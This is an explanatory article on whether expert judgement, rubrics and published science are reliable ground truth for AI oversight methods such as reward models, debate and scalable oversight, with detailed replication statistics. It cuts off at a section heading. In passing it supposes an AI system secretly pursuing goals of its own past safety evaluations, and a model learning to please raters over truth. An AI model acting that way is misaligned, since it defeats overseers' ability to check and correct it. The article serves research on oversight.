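# How reliable scientific consensus and expert judgement are as ground truth for AI oversight

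## What do alignment methods ask of expert judgement and published science?

AI alignment is the work of making artificial intelligence systems reliably do what people want. AI oversight is the checking that goes with it. People, or other AI systems working on their behalf, inspect what a model produces, reward good outputs during training and try to catch harmful ones afterwards. Both alignment and oversight depend on some way of telling good outputs from bad. Running a computer program may be enough to judge it. To judge medical advice, a summary of research or a verdict on whether a new model is safe to release, developers usually rely on experts in the subject or on published research about it.

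An anchor is a human judgement or published result that an oversight method treats as correct. If an anchor is wrong, the method scores a model that repeats the mistake higher than one that gives the true answer.

In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues find human judgement at every stage of a model's development and use: choosing the training data, learning from people's preferences, auditing the system and monitoring it while it works. Several of them belong to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, write that oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement". They include methods that look automatic, such as constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles chosen by people.

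### Where the human answer enters

Take an invented claim, "drug X lowers blood pressure", and a user who asks a model whether the drug would help.

One common way to train the model starts with human raters, who see several answers to the same question. As the survey *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* (2023) describes, they pick the better of two or rank them all from best to worst. Raters can compare only a small sample of answers, so developers use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any text a numerical score. The advantage, according to *SuperHF* (2023), is that the reward model extends the raters' preferences to answers they never saw. In the standard version, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is σ(R(A) − R(B)), where R is the score and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). If A scores two points higher than B, there is an 88% chance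 that the rater prefers A. Developers then train the main model further to produce high-scoring answers.

If answer A recommends drug X and answer B warns that the evidence is thin, a rater who believes in the drug will pick A. The label records the choice but not the reason, so the reward model cannot distinguish "A is true" from "A is more reassuring". *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early application of the method to text, notes the difficulty that many of its comparisons had no unambiguous right answer. It also warns against testing a model with the same raters who trained it, because a good score would show only that the model had learned to suit those raters.

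Developers who want something firmer than a preference can ask experts to write down what a good answer contains. The simplest form is an answer key, a list of correct answers that a program uses to score the model. A rubric is more detailed and lists explicit criteria for each question. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys the use of rubrics and gives the example of HealthBench, a medical test for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 conversations, or about ten per conversation.

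Rubrics now serve for training as well as testing. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compute the reward as the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets:

r = (w₁c₁ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + … + w_k)

Each c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 otherwise, and each w is that criterion's weight. An ordinary answer key is the special case with a single criterion. In one version of their method, essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. A rubric for the drug question might contain "states that drug X lowers blood pressure" (essential), "advises checking for interactions with other medicines" (important) and "mentions how soon the drug takes effect" (optional). An answer that meets all three scores 1.0, and one that denies the effect but meets the other two scores 0.5. If drug X does not lower blood pressure, the false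 answer scores twice as high as the true one.

For most of their training data, Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria per question from a reference answer, which stood in for expert supervision. Another model then applied the criteria. A mistake in the reference answer can therefore become a criterion, and the trained model can be rewarded for repeating it and learn to do so, without a physician or anyone else reviewing it.

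Published science can supply the reference answer directly. *ResearchQA* (2025) generated questions, reference answers and rubrics from sections of survey articles. It kept questions that stand alone and do not allow too wide a range of acceptable answers, and labelled each with the date of its source article. If a survey article reported that drug X lowers blood pressure, a model earns credit for reporting the same. Models also use the literature when they search for papers and cite them. Some of the rubrics that Chen and colleagues describe check an answer against an outside body of knowledge. Such a check establishes only that the answer matches its source, so a well-cited false statement passes if the trial behind the source was wrong.

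Human judgement plays a smaller but still indispensable part in scalable oversight, the family of methods meant to let people supervise AI work they could not reliably judge unaided. AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda describes the idea as reducing hard problems to easier ones on which "human judgment can be relied upon". For example, nobody can tell at a glance whether a health service should recommend drug X to patients over seventy, but a person might be able to judge whether the investigators assigned patients to the drug at random, whether blood pressure fell more than it would by chance, and whether the patients in the trial resemble people over seventy. Even so, two good cardiologists could easily differ on whether the patients are similar enough. In debate, a related method, two AI systems argue opposing sides and try to narrow the dispute to a point the judge can settle.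 In both cases, the answer to the large question depends on a person's answers to the small ones.

Researchers need reliable reference answers even to test whether an oversight method works. Shi and colleagues chose test sets whose labels were at least 90% accurate and backed by experts or curated answer keys. That threshold is sensible, but if one label in ten is wrong, an overseer who never errs scores only 90%, and one who scores higher must be sharing some of the labels' mistakes.

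### One expert, one finding, a consensus

The drug example mixes three anchors that should be treated separately. A physician who writes a criterion contributes one expert's judgement. A trial of drug X is one published finding. A scientific consensus is broad, stable agreement among the relevant specialists, for example that high blood pressure raises the risk of stroke.

Individual experts, published studies and scientific consensus go wrong for different reasons. A physician may be tired, or ten years out of date. A trial may have enrolled too few patients, or been published because its result was striking while trials with duller results went unpublished. A consensus can rest on an assumption that everyone in the field learned as a student and nobody has since had reason to examine.

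For this reason, the reliability of one anchor is weak evidence about the reliability of another. Suppose that half of all first trials of new blood-pressure drugs gave misleading results. Doctors could still be right that lowering blood pressure reduces the risk of stroke, because that belief rests on many trials of many drugs by separate teams, and one bad trial would hardly change it. So evidence that journals publish many false findings is not evidence that settled claims are false. Likewise, a model graded against last month's paper can be graded wrongly even if settled claims are reliable. An individual physician can misjudge a routine case on which the consensus is sound, or can report the consensus accurately and be wrong because the consensus is wrong.

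*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives a historical example of a whole field being wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light waves travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. The example shows that a consensus can be wrong but not how often this happens, which an overseer would need to know.

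Scientists have more routine checks for a single finding, and they use three terms to distinguish them. A result is reproducible if another analyst who repeats the same analysis on the same data gets the reported result. It is analytically robust if other reasonable analyses of the same data give a similar result, and replicable if new data on the same question give a similar result. For drug X, these checks would mean rerunning the investigators' code, making a different but defensible choice about patients who dropped out, and recruiting new patients. A chance result in the original sample will reappear every time the code is rerun, so replication rates, the shares of findings that hold up in new data, measure something that a check of the code cannot.

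### Random, systematic and correlated error

The harm a wrong anchor does depends on whether other judges would make the same mistake. Suppose drug X lowers blood pressure by 5 points, and five experts estimate the effect at 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. Four of them are wrong, but the average of all five is 5. This is random error, which varies from judge to judge and shrinks when many independent judgements are averaged.

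Now suppose that all five experts relied on trials in which staff measured the treated patients at a calmer time of day, which made the drug look 4 points stronger. Their estimates become 6, 8, 9, 10 and 12, with an average of 9. Adding a thousand more experts who read the same trials would not bring the average closer to 5. Averaging does not remove this kind of error, called systematic error, because most judges of the question share it. The spread among the experts is the same in both cases, so nobody could tell from the estimates alone which case they were in.

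Real panels often fall somewhere in between. Their members' errors are correlated, meaning they tend to occur together, because the judges share data, training, assumptions or incentives. If each judge's error has variance s² and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ, the average of n judges has error variance s²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). This variance approaches zero as the panel grows if ρ is zero, but if ρ is 0.25, the average of a hundred judges has about the same error variance as the average of four independent ones, and adding more judges barely helps.

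A majority vote similarly strengthens whatever tendency the voters already have. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) cites Condorcet's jury theorem for this point. If eleven independent experts are each right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question, their majority is right 92% of the time. But if the question is misleading and each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right only 25% of the time.

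Bodies of research have the same weakness. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that a new AI system is not secretly pursuing goals of its own. The danger looks small if the ten results are treated as independent. But if they all depend on the same theory of how AI agents behave, a mistake in that theory could make them all wrong.

Agreement is a poor substitute for correctness. An agreement rate, the frequency with which two judges give the same verdict, measures consistency. If two graders are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and err independently, they agree on 68% of questions, and when they agree they are right 94% of the time. If they instead learned from the same textbook and make exactly the same mistakes, they agree on every question but are still right only 80% of the time. The second pair therefore gives an overseer less information, despite its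 perfect agreement rate. Measures of accuracy such as Youden's index, the rate at which a grader accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones, avoid this problem, but computing them requires knowing the right answers from another source.

Some oversight designs make reliance on agreement a mathematical assumption. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) analyses a judge who hears two AI advisers, and assumes that the judge almost always accepts their answer when they end up with the same one. This is a plausible assumption about judges, but it also means that the judge will almost always accept an error that both advisers share.

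Raters can also share errors that affect preference labels. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, describes distortions that psychologists have documented for decades. For example, an irrelevant third option shifts people's choice between two others, and people stop searching once something looks good enough. Hiring more raters with the same habits would not cancel out these distortions.

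### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and the assumption under test

These problems affect some kinds of work more than others. Bowkis and colleagues, following the alignment researcher Jan Leike, place tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, and competent experts may disagree. Calculating the average fall in blood pressure from the trial's data is crisp, while deciding what the trial implies for patients is fuzzy.

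Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. People recognise a bus in a photograph, for example, without being able to say exactly how. The harder cases are fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, and Bowkis and colleagues count much of scientific research among them. There may still be no better way to grade such work than human judgement. The forum post *benchmarking real work* names qualitative grading by people as one gold standard for fuzzy tasks, for instance asking a software project's maintainers whether they would accept a change that an AI wrote.

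The researchers who build on human judgement do not suppose that it is infallible. Irving and Askell observe that if people answered every question about their values reliably and accurately, the only remaining uncertainty would lie in the machine learning. They then give four reasons why people will not:

- People have cognitive and ethical biases, and quick answers bring these out.
- They lack specialist knowledge, and some questions need more of it than any one person has.
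- Some problems take more computation than a human mind can perform.
- What counts as correct can depend on the customs of a particular community.

Irving and Askell still believe that a right answer exists as a meaningful concept. They suggest defining it as the answer a person would give if they had all the world's knowledge, unlimited time to think, and their biases pointed out to them. Debate is one attempt to approximate that answer with ordinary judges. They expect it to work for judges above some threshold of ability and to amplify the biases of judges below it. They say that this threshold is an intuition and that they do not know which side of it people are on.

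To run experiments on this, they propose questions with an agreed answer, "either between the two debaters or more broadly in their field". They call this "only approximate truth", but good enough for informative experiments. That may be so, but they treat the two kinds of agreement alike, and agreement between two debaters could be far less reliable than the consensus of a discipline.

AISI's more recent work keeps the same structure. In its research agenda, AISI assumes that a model's outputs have "some in-theory knowable ground truth quality", even when nobody can see it immediately, and looks for ways to recover it from raters with limited attention and shared biases. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris and colleagues list "expertise-limited verification" among five bottlenecks in human supervision, and aim to amplify human signals so that they stay reliable when AI systems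 work beyond unaided human expertise.

The fairly modest assumption being tested is therefore that right answers exist, and that people find them often enough to steer a model when they have suitable help and are asked small enough questions. Irving is also an author of *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, which raises some of the sharpest doubts about this assumption. Bowkis and colleagues object that current scalable oversight methods rely on a single person being able to judge each part of a problem clearly and correctly, even though some parts will stay fuzzy however finely anyone divides them. They still think dividing a problem helps as long as people judge each part better than they would judge the whole, but they consider it an open question whether this holds for alignment research.

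## How often do published findings hold up when the study is repeated?

A published finding is easier to check than an expert's judgement or a consensus, because other researchers can repeat the study. When developers take reference answers from the literature, as *ResearchQA* did with survey articles, the share of findings that hold up when repeated gives a rough first estimate of how many of those answers are wrong. The estimate is only rough because a repeat study can fail to support a true claim or appear to confirm a false one.

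Most of the findings that researchers have tried to repeat are statistical. By convention, a result is statistically significant if data at least as extreme would occur less than 5% of the time when there is no real effect. A study's power is its chance of producing a significant result when the effect is real and has a given size. A replication with 99% power therefore misses a real effect of that size about once in a hundred attempts.

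In the early 2010s, Brian Nosek and colleagues in the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies and matched the original result 39% of the time (The New York Times, 2026). Of 307 psychology replications, 64% gave a significant result in the original direction, with effects 68% as large as those in the original studies, according to figures cited in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021).

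### The SCORE replications

The broadest evidence comes from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency funded to find out whether people or machines can predict which research claims will hold up. Scoring those predictions required many real replications, and *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of those replications.

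Tyner and colleagues began with 3,900 papers published from 2009 to 2018 in 62 well-known journals in business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology. They picked the papers at random within each journal and year, and made 1,500 of them eligible for replication. A replication could go ahead only if a team with the right skills and resources came forward. Teams started on 198 papers and finished 164, which contained 274 tested claims. Psychology supplied 25% of the eligible papers but 35% of the completed ones. Costly studies were probably less likely to be repeated, and Tyner and colleagues say such studies could plausibly replicate better, worse or about the same.

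Every claim was a positive result about people or human organisations, backed by a statistical test. The replicating teams used the original materials where they could get them. Before starting, they sent their plans to independent reviewers, and to at least one original author if that person agreed, and then publicly registered the final plan. They collected new data for 98 papers and used existing data that the original authors had not used, such as another survey, for the other 66. The samples were usually much larger than the originals, with a median of 545 compared with 206.

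Of the 164 papers, 49.3% replicated (95% confidence interval 43.8% to 54.7%), meaning that the repeat study found a significant result with the same pattern as the original. Another 40.4% produced no significant result, and 9.7% produced a significant result in the opposite direction. These figures weight each paper equally, so a paper with three tested claims, two of which replicated, counts as two-thirds of a success. Weighting each claim equally instead gives a replication rate of 55.1% (151 of 274 claims). This rate is higher because papers with many tested claims did somewhat better than papers with one.

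The replications also tended to find smaller effects. Tyner and colleagues converted as many results as they could to a correlation coefficient, r, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when one predicts the other perfectly. The median r fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Squaring r gives the share of variation that the two things have in common, so for the typical finding that share fell from about 6% to about 1%. In 80% of the papers, the replication found a smaller effect than the original.

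Replication success rates ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but the education figure is based on 13 papers, and differences of this size could easily arise by chance. The rate also did not change significantly with the year of publication.

### Thirteen ways to count a success

Significance is a crude test of whether two studies agree. A replication can miss the 5% threshold by a hair while finding nearly the same effect, or clear it with an effect a tenth the size. Tyner and colleagues therefore applied thirteen yes-or-no measures, each to the papers that met its assumptions. The strictest measure counted 28.6% of papers as replicated and the most lenient 74.8%; the median was 49.3%. Seven of the measures give an idea of where the spread comes from:

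| Measure | The replication succeeds if | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis | the original and new data, pooled, are significant in the original direction | 75% |
| Small telescopes | the new data do not show an effect too small for the original study to have had a fair chance of detecting | 69% |
| Researchers' own verdict | the replicating team or a coordinator judges that it succeeded | 51% |
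| Significance | the new result is significant with the same pattern | 49% |
| Original interval | the new estimate falls inside the original's 95% confidence interval | 39% |
| Bayes factor | the new data favour an effect over no effect by more than ten to one | 35% |
| Replication interval | the original estimate falls inside the replication's 95% confidence interval | 29% |

The highest replication rate deserves the least weight because it comes from pooling the original results with the new data. Every original result in the sample was positive, so pooling biases the outcome toward the original claim. Tyner and colleagues consider this measure useful only where it is safe to assume that journals did not select for positive results. The interval measures are strict in a different way, because they also count a replication as a failure if its effect is much larger than the original effect.

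The figure that matters to an overseer depends on what the answer key records. If the key records only that an effect exists and its direction, the significance measure is a fair guide, and about half the entries would have held up. If the key records a size ("the programme raised test scores by a quarter of a standard deviation"), the interval measures are a better guide, and only 29% to 39% would have held up. On most of the entries that failed, a model would lose points for giving a smaller and more accurate number. A grader could avoid some of these errors by asking for the direction of an effect and leaving its size out of the rubric.

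### Beyond the social sciences

The best-documented replication project in laboratory science covered preclinical cancer research, which uses cells and animals before trials in patients. Its team planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 high-impact papers published between 2010 and 2012, and completed 50 experiments from 23 papers. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes the obstacles to completing the others. These included missing basic statistics in many papers and a lack of public data, with the data needed to calculate effect sizes publicly accessible for only 4 of the 193 experiments. The project's success rate covers only the experiments that the team completed.

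The 50 completed experiments covered 158 separate effects, such as a treatment's influence on tumour size and on survival. Errington and colleagues could apply a significance test to 97 effects that the original papers had reported as positive numerical results. Of these, 43% were significant in the original direction, 49% were not significant and 7% were significant in the opposite direction. If the replications had been statistically consistent with the originals, about 87% should have been significant in the original direction. The median positive effect was 85% smaller than in the original experiments. The confidence interval around the 43% is wide, from 25% to 62%, because many effects came from the same few papers.

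The success rate is higher under a weaker test, which requires only that the replication find an effect in the same direction as the original. Of the positive effects, 79% passed this test, but pure noise would pass it half the time.

Drug companies had earlier reported less success in repeating promising studies in cancer and related fields. Errington and colleagues cite success rates of 25% at Bayer and 11% at Amgen. The companies released very little about which studies had failed or how they had repeated them, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the failure was due to the original work. In research on the nerve disease ALS, an institute tested more than 100 potential drugs in a mouse model in which earlier research had reported benefits, and found that none worked. Eight of those drugs had failed in clinical trials involving thousands of patients.

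Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, compare preclinical research to a diagnostic test that picks out the ideas worth trying in patients. They accept that it currently passes many findings that do not reproduce. They also ask whether it is right about the ideas it rejects, which cannot be learned from replicating positive findings. An answer key based on the literature has the same gap, because unsupported "yes" entries are much easier to look for than true effects that researchers gave up on.

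High-impact cancer papers may not resemble ordinary laboratory work. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative's *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science* (2026) instead drew its experiments from papers by researchers based in Brazil. Laboratories across the country repeated experiments that used three common methods. The journal eLife judged the supporting evidence convincing but asked for a clearer presentation of the results. Choosing experiments by country and method includes routine work that a list of famous papers would miss, but the resulting estimate covers only those three methods.

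None of these projects sampled chemistry, physics or machine learning, so their percentages can't be used as replication rates for those fields. There are individual examples of both success and failure. According to The New York Times, the geochemist Clair Patterson dated the Earth to 4.5 billion years in 1953, 1.2 billion more than earlier estimates, and determined critics failed to overturn the figure. The newspaper also reports that the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell recently repeated an AI study and could not match its results, and that a journal rejected her paper for lack of novelty. Two cases can't establish a rate, but Mitchell's shows how failed replications can go unpublished. A model that searches the journals, or an expert who writes a rubric from them, would then find the original claim and nothing against it.

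Even within the fields it surveyed, SCORE left out qualitative research and claims that an effect is absent, and its papers stop at 2018. For AI oversight, the most awkward gap is the lack of a replication rate for machine learning, because Bowkis and colleagues worry about evidence from that field when they imagine ten papers on whether a new system is safe.

### Why a failed replication does not prove a claim false

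Tyner and colleagues argue that a 49% replication rate does not mean half of published findings are false. Their reasons can be checked, at least partly, against their own data.

A replication may fail because the setting has changed since the original study. Suppose an American study from 2009 used President Obama to test a claim about political behaviour. A team repeating it now has to choose between Obama, the current president and the leader of the participants' own country, and the right choice depends on which feature of the original mattered. If the team chooses wrongly, it tests a different claim. Reviews by the original authors should have caught the more obvious mistakes of this kind. Also, if failures came mainly from the difficulty of recreating old experiments, replications with newly collected data should have succeeded clearly less often than those using existing data. The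 success rates were 47.8% of papers with new data and 51.4% with existing data. The difference is small, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a larger one.

The reversals are harder to dismiss, because nearly one paper in ten gave a significant result in the opposite direction when the study was repeated, far more than chance should produce. Some of these effects may differ in direction between populations or periods. The original findings could then be correct for the people and time studied, but an answer key that records "X increases Y" without specifying where or when would still be wrong for many of the people who ask a model the question.

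A replication can also miss a real effect by chance. SCORE's replications were large enough to make this rare if the published effects were about the right size. Their median power to detect the original effect was 99.6%, and 86% of them had at least 75% power. If the true effects were a quarter smaller than published, median power would still be 94.5% for replications with new data and 83.7% for those with existing data. In the cancer project, Errington and colleagues checked whether non-significant results clustered just short of the significance threshold, which would suggest that some replications had narrowly missed real effects. They found no such cluster, and the distribution of non-significant results was roughly what they would expect if there were no effects to find. These checks don't rule out true effects far smaller than published, which even a large replication can miss.

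Selecting positive results also tends to inflate the original effect sizes, because studies that overestimate an effect by chance are more likely to reach significance. When someone repeats these studies, the estimates tend to fall back towards the truth, which is called regression to the mean. To see how much their own selection had contributed, Tyner and colleagues collected all the outcomes from 200 papers, significant or not. Of 3,066 claims, 89.6% were significant. Choosing only the positive claims therefore excluded few published results, so most of the filtering must have happened earlier, when researchers decided what to write up and journals decided what to accept.

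Selection can thus explain part of the drop in effect sizes without any misconduct or bad method, but the published numbers are still wrong. A developer who copies effect sizes from journals also copies a systematic error, because selection nearly always makes effects look larger than they are.

The few original null results in these projects replicated more often than the positive ones, as one would expect if selection for positive findings causes many of the failed replications. When Errington and colleagues combined five measures of success, 12 of 15 null effects replicated (80%), compared with 39 of 97 positive effects (40%). But 15 is a small sample, and an experiment too small to detect anything can easily seem to replicate a null result.

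A successful replication also calls for caution, because it and the original study can find the same misleading pattern if they share a faulty questionnaire or overlook the same hidden cause. Tyner and colleagues make the more general point that a published finding is not necessarily true.

### From a replication rate to a share of true claims

Simple algebra can turn a replication rate into an estimate of how many claims are true. Suppose that a share T of the tested claims is true. True claims replicate at a rate equal to the power of the replications. False claims sometimes replicate by luck. A standard test gives a false alarm 5% of the time, and half of those false alarms fall in the original direction, so 2.5% of false claims appear to succeed. The overall replication rate R is then

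R = T × power + (1 − T) × 0.025

and solving for T gives

T = (R − 0.025) / (power − 0.025)

With SCORE's replication rate of 0.493 and power of 99%, T, the share of claims that are true, is 0.468/0.965, or about 48%. If the true effects are smaller than published and the real power is only 75%, T is 0.468/0.725, or about 65%, because more of the failed replications are of true claims.

The formula depends on strong assumptions. Each claim must be either true, with a real effect in the stated direction, or false, with no effect. The replication must test the same claim as the original. A single average power must describe the true claims, and the tests must produce false positives at their stated rate.

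The formula requires mean power, and 99% is close to the median. Tyner and colleagues report mean power of 97.3% for replications with new data and 86.8% for those with existing data. The mean over all the papers is therefore about 93%, which raises T to 52%. For power to be as low as 75%, the true effects would have to be much smaller than the published ones. By the usual normal approximation, a replication with 99.6% power to detect the published effect has 75% power if the true effect is 57% as large, and about 64% if it is half as large. Differences of that size are quite plausible, given how far the median effect fell, but the fall can't be used directly to estimate them because false claims also lower the median.

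The assumption about false alarms fits the data worst. Even if every claim were false, only 2.5% of replications should be significant in the wrong direction, but SCORE found 9.7%. Something else is producing significant results, perhaps effects that change direction between settings or tests that give too many false alarms. If this unknown cause affects only the claims that are not true, and produces as many results in the original direction as against it, then 9.7 points of the 49.3% are spurious successes and T becomes (0.493 − 0.097)/power. This version treats the possible causes more crudely, but it fits the observed reversals better.

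| Size of true effects | Average power | Share true, standard formula | Share true, adjusted for reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published (near median power) | 99% | 48% | 40% |
| As published (mean power) | 93% | 52% | 43% |
| 57% of published | 75% | 65% | 53% |
| Half of published | 64% | 76% | 62% |

The estimate ranges from 40% to 76% depending on the assumptions. Sampling error matters much less, since putting the ends of SCORE's confidence interval into the standard formula at 99% power gives 43% and 54%. More replications of the same size would narrow that range but would not show which row of the table is right, because false claims and exaggerated true ones both lower the replication rate. Much larger replications could separate the two, because they would detect true effects even when those are smaller than first reported.

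The probability that a claim is true after one failed replication depends on the replication's power and the share of claims that were true to begin with. At 99% power, with 48% of claims true to begin with, that probability is about 1%. At 75% power, with 65% true to begin with, it is about 32%. In the second case, if an overseer deleted every entry that had failed once, nearly a third of the deleted entries would be true. After a successful replication, the claim is about 97% or 98% likely to be true in either case under the standard formula, but only 80% likely under the adjusted version.

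The cancer project gives nearly the same estimate. With its 43% replication rate and the expected 87% as the power, the standard formula puts the share of true findings at about 48%. The close agreement is partly luck, because the confidence interval on the 43% is wide enough that the share could be anywhere from about 27% to 70%.

An answer key that treated findings like SCORE's as correct might be wrong on between a quarter and three-fifths of its entries. That would make it poor ground truth, but the estimate applies only to single positive findings. It doesn't extend to good survey articles, which weigh several studies and may leave out the weakest. It also doesn't extend to settled consensus, although that can fail too, as when later trials overturn established medical practices.

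### Repeating the analysis on the same data

Some results fail before anyone collects new data. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether SCORE researchers could reproduce a paper's reported numbers by running the same analysis on the same data. The researchers took a random sample of 600 papers from the same 62 journals and the same ten years, looked for each paper's data online, and wrote to its authors if they could not find the data. Data were available for only 24% of the papers.

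Miske and colleagues precisely reproduced 53.6% of the 143 papers they could assess, meaning that every reported statistic matched. They reproduced 73.5% at least approximately, with effects within 15% of the original and p-values, which determine statistical significance, within 0.05. Rates were much higher when researchers had shared their data and code. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that 91% of papers with both available were reproduced at least approximately and 77% precisely. When analysts had to rebuild the dataset from public sources such as a census, the rates were 38% and 11%.

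A low rate in that last group does not show that the papers were wrong, because an analyst working from a short description of a method has to guess how the original researchers handled missing answers or odd values, and may guess differently. Miske and colleagues point out that their headline figure also depends on how papers with missing data are treated. Over 70% of papers reproduce at least approximately if those papers are excluded, but the figure is 17.5% if they are counted as failures. The first figure is the better guide to whether papers report their results accurately, while the second estimates how often an overseer could check a paper with similar effort.

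Journals can change this by requiring authors to share data. In 2018, 27% of the 62 journals did so, and by mid-2025, 52% did. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues, 2026) reports reanalyses of 110 articles, 79 in economics and 31 in political science, published in 2022 and 2023 in 12 leading journals that already required both data and code. Many of the teams that did the reanalyses formed at one-day events called replication games, and most teams chose their paper from a shortlist.

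About 85% of the results were reproducible. The teams then changed the analysis in ways they considered reasonable, for example by adding control variables or leaving out extreme cases. Of the estimates that had originally been significant, 72% stayed significant in the same direction. The median effect was 99% of its published size. The estimates held up least well when the teams changed how the analysis measured the outcome, with only 45% of the significant ones staying significant.

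In a smaller set of reanalyses, the teams used new data, and 87% of significant estimates held up. In SCORE, 42.5% of economics papers replicated, but the two figures measure different things. Brodeur and colleagues counted 370 individual estimates, and the new data often came from a later wave of the same survey or a comparable source. The papers they reanalysed were also more recent, mostly not experiments, and from journals with unusually strict rules. They warn that their sample may give an "optimistic upper bound" on reproducibility. SCORE's economics figure comes from only 24 papers. Neither figure is enough to conclude that economics is much more or much less reliable than neighbouring fields.

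The teams found coding errors in about a quarter of the studies, excluding trivial problems such as missing software packages. Many of the errors did not affect the conclusions. The serious ones included large numbers of duplicated observations and a treatment variable that marked the wrong people as treated. The true rate is probably higher, because many authors had shared only cleaned data, which hides any mistakes made in the cleaning. *Reproducibility and Robustness of Economics and Political Science by Method and Field* (2026), a follow-up on 248 studies, reports that 91% of teams could reproduce the original paper from the authors' materials, but about 55% found some inconsistency in the research.

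Automated oversight can easily rerun a paper's code and score the result, but this check can miss errors in the code itself. Code with a mislabelled variable gives the same wrong number every time, so a checker that only compared outputs would pass it. Finding the mistake takes someone who reads the code and knows what the variable should have meant.

Spotting fragile results also seems to take experience. Brodeur and colleagues asked six independent groups of analysts what predicted whether a result would survive reanalysis. Among results that were originally significant, the clearest pattern was that reanalysis teams with more coding experience found lower robustness. Brodeur and colleagues think that experienced teams are better at spotting fragile results, and that the 72% would probably have been lower if equally skilled people had examined every paper.

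## Do experts who analyse the same data reach the same conclusion?

The reanalysis teams in Brodeur and colleagues' project started from a finished analysis and changed parts of it. In a many-analysts study, the organisers give several researchers the same data and question, and each researcher chooses the whole analysis and works separately. If their answers differ, the analysts must have read the question differently, measured something differently, dropped different records, fitted different statistical models or made mistakes. Chance differences between samples cannot explain the disagreement, because everyone has the same data.

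Someone analysing the trial of drug X has to decide whether to count patients who dropped out, whether to use the last blood-pressure reading or an average of several, and whether to adjust for age. Ten such yes-or-no decisions allow 1,024 analyses, and a published paper usually reports only a few. If other competent analysts would have reached a different conclusion, an answer key based on the paper depends partly on who happened to analyse the data.

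### One hundred claims, at least five analysts each

Most many-analysts studies have used one or two datasets, and the organisers may have picked questions that were likely to divide people. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel and colleagues, 2026) instead used a stratified random sample of 100 studies published from 2009 to 2018. For each study, at least five researchers reanalysed the same claim using the original data. In total, 457 researchers carried out 504 reanalyses. For each reanalysis, the researcher tested the claim in whatever way they thought best and reported one main result.

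Aczel and colleagues compared the results by converting them, where possible, to Cohen's d. This is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If test scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, a course that raises the average by 3 points has a d of 0.20. The researchers decided in advance to count two results as the same if they were within 0.05 of each other, which on this test would be three-quarters of a point.

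By that standard, 34% of the reanalyses matched the original result. Even with a wider tolerance of 0.20, only 57% did. That tolerance is generous, because the median original effect was 0.43 and an estimate about half that size would still count as a match.

The analysts agreed more often about conclusions than about numbers. They reached the original conclusion in 74% of the reanalyses, found no effect or could not tell in 24%, and found the opposite effect in 2%. More than half of the analysts supported the original claim for 80 of the 100 claims, but all of them did for only 34.

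These figures suggest that some claims are much less likely than others to hold up when reanalysed. If each analyst independently had a 74% chance of agreeing with each claim, all five would agree on about 22% of claims. The actual figure of 34% is higher because disagreement was concentrated on certain claims. A developer could therefore learn a good deal by commissioning a few fresh analyses of each finding before adding it to an answer key, and could leave out findings on which the analysts disagree.

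All the analysts agreed with the original conclusion for 47% of the 36 experimental studies, but for only 27% of the 64 observational studies, which used data such as surveys and official records. This is probably because experimenters control how the data arise and measure fewer things, so analysts have fewer choices to make.

Analysts who rated their statistical skill highly departed from the original results about as often as those who rated it lower. Most ratings were near the top of the scale, however, so the comparison is weak evidence about beginners. Only 8% of the analysts said they already knew the original study.

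The true level of agreement could be lower or higher than 74%. Aczel and colleagues left out studies whose data they could not obtain or whose published numbers they could not reproduce, and these may well be less robust. The analysts also had the original paper, which may have led them to use similar methods. But some may have looked for a new result because scientists get credit for novelty. The reanalyses also tended to find smaller effects, with a median d of 0.35. Either the original authors favoured analyses that gave large effects or the new analysts favoured ones that gave small effects, and we cannot tell which from the data.

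Repeating a study with new participants would not settle such disagreements, because replicators usually copy the original analysis. A result that depends on one debatable choice can replicate every time if everyone makes the same choice.

### Football, finance, brains and blue tits

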